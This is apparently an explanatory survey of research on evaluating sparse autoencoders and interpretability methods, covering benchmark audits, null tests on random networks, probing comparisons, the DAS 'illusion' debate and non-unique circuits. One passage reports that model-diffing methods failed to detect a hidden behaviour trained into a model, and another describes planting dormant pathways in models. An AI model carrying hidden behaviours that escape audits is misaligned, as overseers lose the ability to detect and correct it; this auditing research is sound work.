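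Sparse probing did reasonably well. When the concepts were combinations of features, some of which the SAE was too small to learn, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on how many features the probe used. TPP at its standard setting had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but fell to −0.64 with 500, where it tended to rank worse SAEs higher. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions and strengths, and SCR at its standard setting scored it below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

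He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong. The case against SCR is less clear, because most of its worst failures occur when 50 or more features are deleted, and Karvonen and colleagues had mainly reported results for 20. But when Chanin varied the artificial model, SCR's correlation at 10 features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, and a researcher working on a real language model can't know which case applies.

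The audit weakens the Matryoshka result but doesn't overturn it, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which that design came first. Chanin also found that the metrics rank SAEs in broadly similar ways when the SAEs are very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44), but that their rankings are barely related when the SAEs are similar (0.08). The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs over other designs is therefore more believable than a small advantage of one Matryoshka variant over another. Most new SAE papers report small advantages.

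Chanin couldn't check RAVEL or automated interpretability against the artificial data, because both need real language. He left out absorption on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific fault. That is reasonable, but it means he didn't test the metric he had helped to implement for SAEBench. The artificial data are also based on the assumption that a model's activations are sums of feature directions. If they aren't, even sparse probing's good result may not hold for real models.

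### Who built the two benchmarks

SAEBench has 15 authors, one of whom, Samuel Marks, listed Anthropic as his affiliation. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall listed no affiliation, but all three have written reports for Google DeepMind. Nanda and Marks helped design the suite and supervised the project, while Conmy and McDougall helped implement individual metrics. So researchers from two frontier labs helped build a shared benchmark, which is evidence against the claim that companies leave evaluation to outsiders.

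The labs, however, mostly contributed advice. Karvonen and Can Rager, both independent, led the project, trained the SAEs and wrote most of the paper. They worked within MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy funded their work with a grant, and Lambda, a cloud company, donated compute. The missing affiliations may mean that some lab researchers took part in a personal capacity. Either way, a few senior people's time is a small commitment for a lab, and philanthropy paid for much of the rest.

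AxBench had no authors from a frontier lab. Seven of the eight were at Stanford and the other, Atticus Geiger, was at the small research group Pr(Ai)²R. Open Philanthropy partly funded this work too. But the team could not have run the test without Google DeepMind's open models and SAEs.

SAEBench, which lab researchers helped build, mostly ranks SAEs against each other, while AxBench, which was built outside the labs, tests whether SAEs are worth using at all. Two cases are weak evidence that authorship explains this difference, especially since Google DeepMind soon published its own disappointing comparisons of SAEs with simple baselines.

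Potts thinks Anthropic could do much more benchmarking. In his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, he writes that his team made AxBench in a few months "on a shoestring budget", and that Anthropic could produce a new version every week without noticing the cost. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have given a scientific reason for holding back. They say interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and need to explore before settling on fixed measures. Potts accepts that benchmarks can make researchers timid, but he argues that without them, attention goes to whoever is already prominent, and an unknown group with a better method cannot prove it is better. By this argument, Anthropic needs benchmarks less than its rivals do, because its ideas get attention anyway.

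Potts also complains that negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to agree with them, and that opinion then became too negative. He is not a neutral observer, since he worked on both AxBench and a competing method. He dates the end of the SAE boom to late March 2025, only two months after AxBench came out, so outside criticism may not have had enough time to change opinion.

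## Sparse autoencoders against random networks and simple probes

A high score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) means little if an SAE with nothing to find would score as well. Null tests can show whether it would. The best-known null tests in interpretability are the 2018 tests of saliency maps, which explain an image classifier's output pixel by pixel.

### The 2018 sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. Everything the classifier has learned is in its parameters, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In the second, they trained a new classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those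 of one trained on the correct labels. If a CT scan classifier's map stays the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that outlines objects without using a classifier.

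Other methods gave a more confusing result. One of them multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient:

$$E_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel and $S$ the classifier's score for a class. A black pixel has $x_i = 0$, so its value on the map is zero whatever the parameters are. A white digit on a black background therefore always gives a map shaped like the digit. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline survived several rounds of randomisation, even though the positive and negative values on the map soon bore no relation to the original ones. A person judging by eye could easily have missed the difference.

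The outcome of a null test can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps were clearly different from a random network's. So the 2018 failure doesn't prove that the method is useless on every task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a similar test in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and standard statistics identified brain regions predictive of social emotions. Similarly, saliency methods, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

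### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the parameter test to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- the model as it was before training began
- the model with all its parameters replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
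- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output

As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

They scored 100 features from each SAE with automated interpretability. A language model described each feature, then used its description to judge whether marked tokens activated that feature. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction quality was also similar between trained and random networks in many settings. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models, which fits a 2023 finding by Anthropic researchers that these scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

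The features themselves suggest why random networks do so well. One feature in a fully random 6.9-billion-parameter network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the name of a lighting company. A feature of this kind is easy to describe correctly, although in this case the language model came up with a description about people who have authority over something. The network needn't have learned anything for such a feature to exist, because even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector. If the input to a layer is a combination of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

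$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The same few components of $z$ are active but lie along new directions, so an SAE can still separate them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which sometimes made the data look sparser in toy experiments. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature they calculated the entropy of its activity across tokens,

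$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there track meaning more than individual words. In the random networks it tended to stay lower.

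The experiment therefore shows that a good interpretability score can't prove an SAE has found learned structure. As Heap and colleagues say explicitly, it doesn't show that SAEs find no such structure. An earlier version of their paper had the bolder title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. They also cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

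### Partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder fixed at random directions, so only the encoder could learn. The second had a trainable decoder, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature switched on.

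These results are for BatchTopK, one popular design, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The probing and causal editing scores come from SAEBench's sparse probing and RAVEL tests.

| | Fully trained | Random decoder | Decoder near random start | Random encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
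| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure comes from the baseline with a random decoder, the editing figure comes from the one whose decoder stayed near its starting point, and no single baseline did well on everything. In their significance tests, across two models and several designs, full training was better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

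The restricted versions are also less random than they sound. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and an SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder. The similarity limit of 0.8 leaves a lot of room too. If $r$ is a random starting direction and $f$ is a true feature at right angles to it, both of length 1, then the direction

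$$d = 0.8r + 0.6f$$

satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. A random direction in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has practically no chance of matching a given true feature closely, but it can still learn a good deal about it.

The interpretability and probing scores fell with the random encoder, which is a harder test for them. Only about 30 per cent of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing accuracy of 0.64 is about what SAEBench found for single entries of the raw activation vector, so the SAE added nothing on this measure. The editing score did worst as a measure, because it fell only to 0.68 when the team tightened the similarity limit from 0.8 to 0.95. A researcher who saw an editing score of 0.7 could therefore conclude very little about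 what the SAE had learned.

In a separate experiment, the team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features packed into 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent, but on a real language model its random versions were as competitive as those of the other designs.

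SAEs have done better in some other null tests. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) took pairs of SAEs trained from different random starts on image models, matched their features, and tested whether the effect of deleting a feature carried over to its match. Of 512 matched pairs, 54 (11%) passed in one setting, 230 (45%) in another and 356 (70%) in the third. None of 4,608 randomly matched pairs passed. Two SAEs can therefore independently find some features that have similar effects on the model.

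*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) includes a weaker test that shuffles activation strengths among features. Shuffling made reconstruction worse, but the paper points out that this could also happen with an SAE whose features are meaningless.

An SAE can also score higher than a random method but lower than a simple one. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) examined a transformer that models how patients' diseases develop, and scored how well simple rules could predict when each feature was active. The median score was 0.70 for SAE features, 0.22 for random directions, and 0.75 for the model's own activations with a threshold applied. However, the thresholded activations lost 81 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.2 per cent for the SAE.

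### Kantamneni's 113 probing tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a named athlete played basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the model's activations at the last token. The baselines were logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For the SAE probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the yes and no examples, as in SAEBench's sparse probing, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

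They expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, because a short list of meaningful features should leave a classifier fewer ways to fit noise. So they tried four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** as few as two training examples
- **Class imbalance:** between 5 and 95 per cent of the examples were "yes"
- **Label noise:** up to half the training labels were wrong
- **Covariate shift:** the test examples differed from the training ones, for instance by being in another language

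When researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test set, some of the wins will be luck. To avoid this, the team picked the method with the best validation score for each task before looking at the test data, and compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made average test performance slightly worse. With scarce or imbalanced data, including them made no meaningful difference. Validation data are misleading under label noise and covariate shift, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings. Logistic regression did better on average.

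One failure under covariate shift involved a feature for the phrase "living room". The feature detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

These results conflicted with a 2024 report from Anthropic, in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the difference to the baselines. Their own SAE probes used only the last token and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When they instead took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, the win rate rose to 19.6 per cent, but their baselines still used only the last token. Adding a baseline that could also use the whole text reduced the SAE win rate to 8.7 per cent.

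SAEs did have some advantages in examining datasets. One feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences exposed many wrong labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Logistic regression exposed such errors too, but the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. Another feature led the team to notice that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They could have found this with an ordinary probe too, but an SAE provides many directions to inspect instead of one.

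AxBench had already found simple methods better than SAEs at detecting concepts, and a probing trial at Google DeepMind soon suggested the same. The 113 datasets have also been useful to people who still work on SAEs, because they now form the newer sparse-probing test in SAEBench. Chanin found this test to be the most reliable of the metrics he audited.

### The argument that SAEs are for discovery

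Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the negative results all come from tasks where the concept is already specified, such as detecting it or steering towards it. They think SAEs, which, unlike probes, need no labels, are better suited to finding unspecified concepts. They aren't surprised that SAE probes do worse than simple probes, since an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activations it was built from.

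Their first piece of evidence is a method for generating hypotheses, for example about why some news headlines attract more readers. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects features that predict readership, and has a language model describe them. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The evidence isn't independent, though, because the same five researchers wrote both the position paper and the study of this method.

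In the other example, Anthropic's researchers studied a language model as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Using a close relative of SAEs, they found that a "rabbit" feature was already active when the model finished the first line, and interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Someone using a probe would have had to guess that "rabbit" was worth looking for.

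Peng and colleagues also partly answer the null tests. Once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label texts for that concept directly and check it without the SAE. An unreliable feature or a bad description, like the one about authority, should fail this check. That makes false discoveries less dangerous, but a method that produces many of them still wastes time. SAEs should therefore be judged on whether they suggest more good hypotheses than other discovery methods.

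Two studies have tested whether SAEs or language models are better at finding unexpected differences between chatbots. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAEs produced valid hypotheses more often than language-model methods in comparisons of several chatbots at once, and about as often in comparisons of two. A hypothesis counted as valid if another language model confirmed that the behaviour's frequency differed by more than one percentage point.

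Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, then built a stronger language-model method. It lists the differences between two chatbots' replies to each prompt, groups similar ones and summarises each group. They tested it on three pairs of models and found that its hypotheses were about as accurate, frequent and interesting as those of the SAE method. The language-model method's descriptions were less tied to particular characters and words. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language-model method reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that one altered model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation.

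Neither method found the hidden behaviour in a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption rarely showed in the replies, and both methods use only text (the SAE is attached to a separate model that reads the replies). Kempf and colleagues think that access to the altered model's activations might have revealed it. Their result therefore weakens the case for using SAEs to analyse text, but leaves open whether SAEs are the best way to discover something that a model represents but doesn't express. The rhyming couplet is an example of such a discovery, but one success doesn't show how often the method would miss something or mislead.

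### Company researchers among the critics

Five of the six people who wrote the 2018 sanity checks paper had Google addresses, and the sixth, Adebayo, then at MIT, did the work during a Google residency programme. Their group, Google Brain, later merged with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind researchers also took part in two of the critical studies of SAEs. Neel Nanda was the senior author of the study of 113 tasks, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan was an adviser. Neither listed an affiliation, but both had helped create the Google DeepMind SAEs that fell short in the study. The other three authors were at MIT and did the work within MATS, and Engels also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. On the other study, Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy advised Kempf and Schrodi, who were at the University of Freiburg and were funded by MATS and German public funders.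 Junior researchers outside the company therefore did most of the work, but people who had built SAEs helped them publish damaging results.

The null tests by Heap and Korznikov came from outside the frontier labs. Heap and colleagues were all at the University of Bristol. Korznikov and colleagues were at HSE University and several research institutes, and had no outside funding for the work. Anthropic ran its own null test in 2023 on a one-layer transformer, and its scores passed, but it was outside researchers who showed that the same kind of score could fail on larger models. They didn't need a lab's resources, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

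## Misleading subspaces and explanations that are not unique

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features in a network that the network never uses. Researchers can intervene to test whether an activation matters, by changing it and checking whether the answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can mislead when a researcher changes only part of an activation vector.

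### A dormant pathway in a three-neuron network

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden activations and then into an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output. The first also holds a copy of $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input.

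Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and on 5, which gives the activations $h_b = (1,0,1)$ and $h_c = (5,0,5)$. The researcher then patches the first run with the second, but only along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third neuron:

$$\tilde h = h_b + (v^\top h_c - v^\top h_b)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The difference between the runs comes from a neuron that the output ignores, and the effect comes from a neuron that is otherwise inactive, so patching either neuron alone would change nothing. A researcher who saw only the output could wrongly conclude that $v$ carries the input.

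This can happen in real networks because they have many unused dimensions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to intervene, on indirect object identification, the name-completion task that the MIB benchmark later adopted. They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, both in an MLP layer that an earlier study had found to contribute little and in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent, the model has no preference on average.

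| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later layers can't read. Replacing the whole layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the heads that copy the name don't read. The three patches had similar effects there, so DAS seems to have found something the model uses. They recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and running further checks on what it finds.

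They found similar directions in a larger GPT-2 model, where a patch could change a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer where the model doesn't appear to store it.

### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, from the group that invented DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think the supposed illusions are ordinary facts about distributed representations. The data determine the directions in which activations vary, and these can overlap with directions that later layers ignore. A genuine direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and removing that part can weaken the patch.

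The same three-neuron network illustrates this. The genuine direction, $(0,0,1)$, splits into a part that does not affect the output, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with the remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

However, this calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled theirs to length one. With rescaling, the output reaches the full 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would help their case, but this result weakens it. The misleading direction also reaches 5, because in a network this small both remainders lie along the same line, so the example doesn't support the test either. The GPT-2 results are more informative, since the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect and the MLP direction did not.

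Wu and colleagues' complaint about the evidence is harder to dismiss. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, against 74.8 per cent for the residual stream. They interpret this as DAS correctly finding nothing in a layer that doesn't matter. The model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, as when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with this much effect would change the answer.

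Wu and colleagues also object that the experiment on facts trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on any others. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and it would be surprising if none existed. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which was tested on new names and sentence templates.

Makelov and colleagues admit they have no definition of the true explanation. The MLP layer might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, in which case patching one direction would separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because a layer with random weights also contains such directions. Wu and colleagues would find such a signal interesting rather than worrying.

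*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the dispute can be resolved if each side says what its explanation is for. A direction that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use can help someone predict and control the model, but it can't tell them what the model does on ordinary inputs. This distinction largely settles the argument over the word "illusion", but it doesn't show how often DAS finds such pathways.

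### How often interventions use dormant pathways

Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions had relied on them.

DAS readily found the planted pathways. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successful interventions worked mostly through them when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Checking whether the patched activations looked normal didn't help identify interventions that worked through a planted pathway, because on this task they were often closer to normal activations than the others.

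Naturally occurring pathways of this kind seem to be rarer. Liu and Chen restricted later neurons to the range of values they take in ordinary runs and checked whether the intervention still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. The figure was about 30 per cent in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, but there Liu and Chen had barred DAS from using the directions that probably carried the genuine signal. Their check can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination of values is unusual. The low figures are therefore reassuring about only one form of the problem, in fairly small models.

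Another warning sign is a learned direction that has a larger effect than the entire state it belongs to. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If replacing the whole state raises a score by 4 and replacing one direction raises it by 12, the other directions must lower it by about 8. DAS usually trains a direction to have as large an effect as possible, so the result tends to exclude the opposing directions. Across fourteen models, training the direction instead to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess in states just before the output. A large effect is therefore poor evidence that DAS has isolated a concept well.

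### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Several explanations can also fit the results of an intervention that works through pathways the model does use. Suppose a network copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only $A$, only $B$, or both reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't narrow these to one explanation, because the two single-neuron circuits are the same size.

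In this case, further interventions determine which circuit is correct. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. Here the circuit is identifiable only with the extra interventions.

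Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a trained network meets the usual standards. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It was small enough for them to test every circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly. The researchers then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

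Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "either input but not both", or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, as MIB does for variables. Both passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

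Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had just one explanation under the circuit-first method. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final section alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons are counted separately. XOR is also an unusually lenient test because, apart from some added noise, it has only four distinct inputs that could expose a wrong explanation. The team found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four gates at once, which suggests that richer behaviour rules some out. A language model has far richer behaviour but also far more components, and nobody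 can list all its circuits to see which matters more. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why.

The lack of a unique explanation matters a lot for predicting what a model will do on untested inputs, since two circuits that give the same results on every test may give different results elsewhere. It doesn't matter for steering the model, where any explanation that works is enough.

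### Explanations as statistical estimates

Three of the four researchers behind the XOR study went on to propose a remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, with a fourth colleague. They would treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated target and a margin of error. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network (such as what happens if someone changes a given neuron), a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

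$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to a question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference. If several explanations have the same lowest error, the researcher should report all of them, or describe what they have in common, instead of picking one.

The proposal also turns null tests into a formal procedure. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network and calculates

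$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random versions does as well, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on probes that use BERT's activations to detect whether a film review is positive. Probes at every trained layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Random layers preserve much of what a review's words reveal, so this result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random versions.

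The team argues that such checks need little compute, because several kinds of randomisation take one run of the model or less. That is true for probes, but checking an SAE takes more, because the researcher has to train a new one on every random version. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours per SAE, so training 20 would take ten days on one graphics processor. A university could manage that, though not for the largest SAEs.

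A low $p$ shows that an explanation beats chance, but it can't distinguish between the 85 circuits, all of which are perfect. Under the proposal, researchers would disclose their choice of questions, but they could still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer. The proposal also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is the use Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs. That exemption is reasonable as long as somebody later tests the hypotheses.

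### One synonym and a different list of concepts

An explanation should also survive small changes to the input that hardly affect its meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model replace one word in a sentence with a synonym, in 50 different ways. They then compared the SAE features that were most active before and after. If $I$ and $I'$ are the two sets of features, each of size $k$, the overlap is

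$$\frac{|I \cap I'|}{k}.$$

Across five combinations of SAE and language model, the overlap averaged between 66 and 73 per cent. Replacing one word with a synonym therefore changed about three features in ten. Replacements chosen to disrupt the SAE changed many more, but barely affected linear probes on the same activations.

Some change is legitimate, because many features respond to particular words and no synonym is exact. But Li and colleagues read the features at the end of an added phrase, "The previous sentence is about", where the model should be representing the general subject. Individual features were more stable. When Li and colleagues tracked a few of the most and least active features in each sentence, no synonym switched any of them on or off.

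A user can therefore put more trust in a strongly active feature than in an SAE's full list of concepts. A tool that compares whole lists to detect a change of subject in a conversation, for instance, could raise a false alarm when only the wording has changed. Li and colleagues suggest looking for ways to separate the reliable features from the noise, and say their results aren't a verdict against SAEs. They also call for robustness, which SAEBench's eight metrics don't include, to become a standard part of SAE evaluation.

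### Whether practice changed

Patching the whole state has become the most common of the controls that these critiques recommend. The benchmarks CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB all report it next to learned directions. It is hard to know whether Makelov and colleagues deserve credit for this, because the comparison is obvious and they weren't the first to patch whole components.

Researchers haven't always drawn the right conclusion from the comparison. *Whose Effect Is It?* gives two examples from 2024. In one, a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where patching the whole state scores exactly 100. In the other, the CausalGym paper reported that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features", although DAS typically scored far higher than the full patch.

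Checks for stability and uniqueness are less established. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers typically report interchange accuracy as a single number with no measure of uncertainty, even though it depends on a sample of inputs and often on a random search. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes null baselines and repeated runs with different random seeds. In its sample audit, an explanation of a circuit passed on null baselines but hadn't been tested with other seeds, though one audit can't show what is typical. There are signs of progress. For example, one team in the 2025 MIB competition discarded connections whose estimated effects were unstable.

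### Who did the work

Makelov and Lange did their research at MATS, with support from the nonprofit AI Safety Support. Neel Nanda supervised them and came up with the idea of the illusion and the three-neuron example. He gave no affiliation, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind. The critique therefore began with someone who was at a frontier lab or would soon join one. But its main target was a method from Stanford, so this isn't an example of a lab exposing its own mistakes.

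The two sides cooperated more than their papers' titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who led the invention of DAS, helped write parts of the critique and then co-wrote the reply. The critics commented on a draft of the reply.

Frontier labs had little visible part in the rest of this research. Méloux and colleagues worked at Université Grenoble Alpes with French public funding, and French public money also supported the *Dead Salmons* proposal. Liu works for a Chinese financial certification authority and Chen for a subsidiary of the oil company PetroChina. Li and colleagues were at Berkeley, Harvard and Bosch, and ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and several companies, including Google and Amazon.

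## Google DeepMind's negative results and change of direction

Google DeepMind invested heavily in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then published evidence against them. This is a fairly direct test of whether incentives alone determine what companies publish, because if they did, a company would keep quiet about the failures of a method it had invested in.

### Gemma Scope

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on SAEs. That work led to Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that AxBench and other outside studies later used. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity levels are counted separately. They cover every layer of Google's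 open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training them took over 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 22 million gigabytes of activations.

Gemma Scope uses a design called JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

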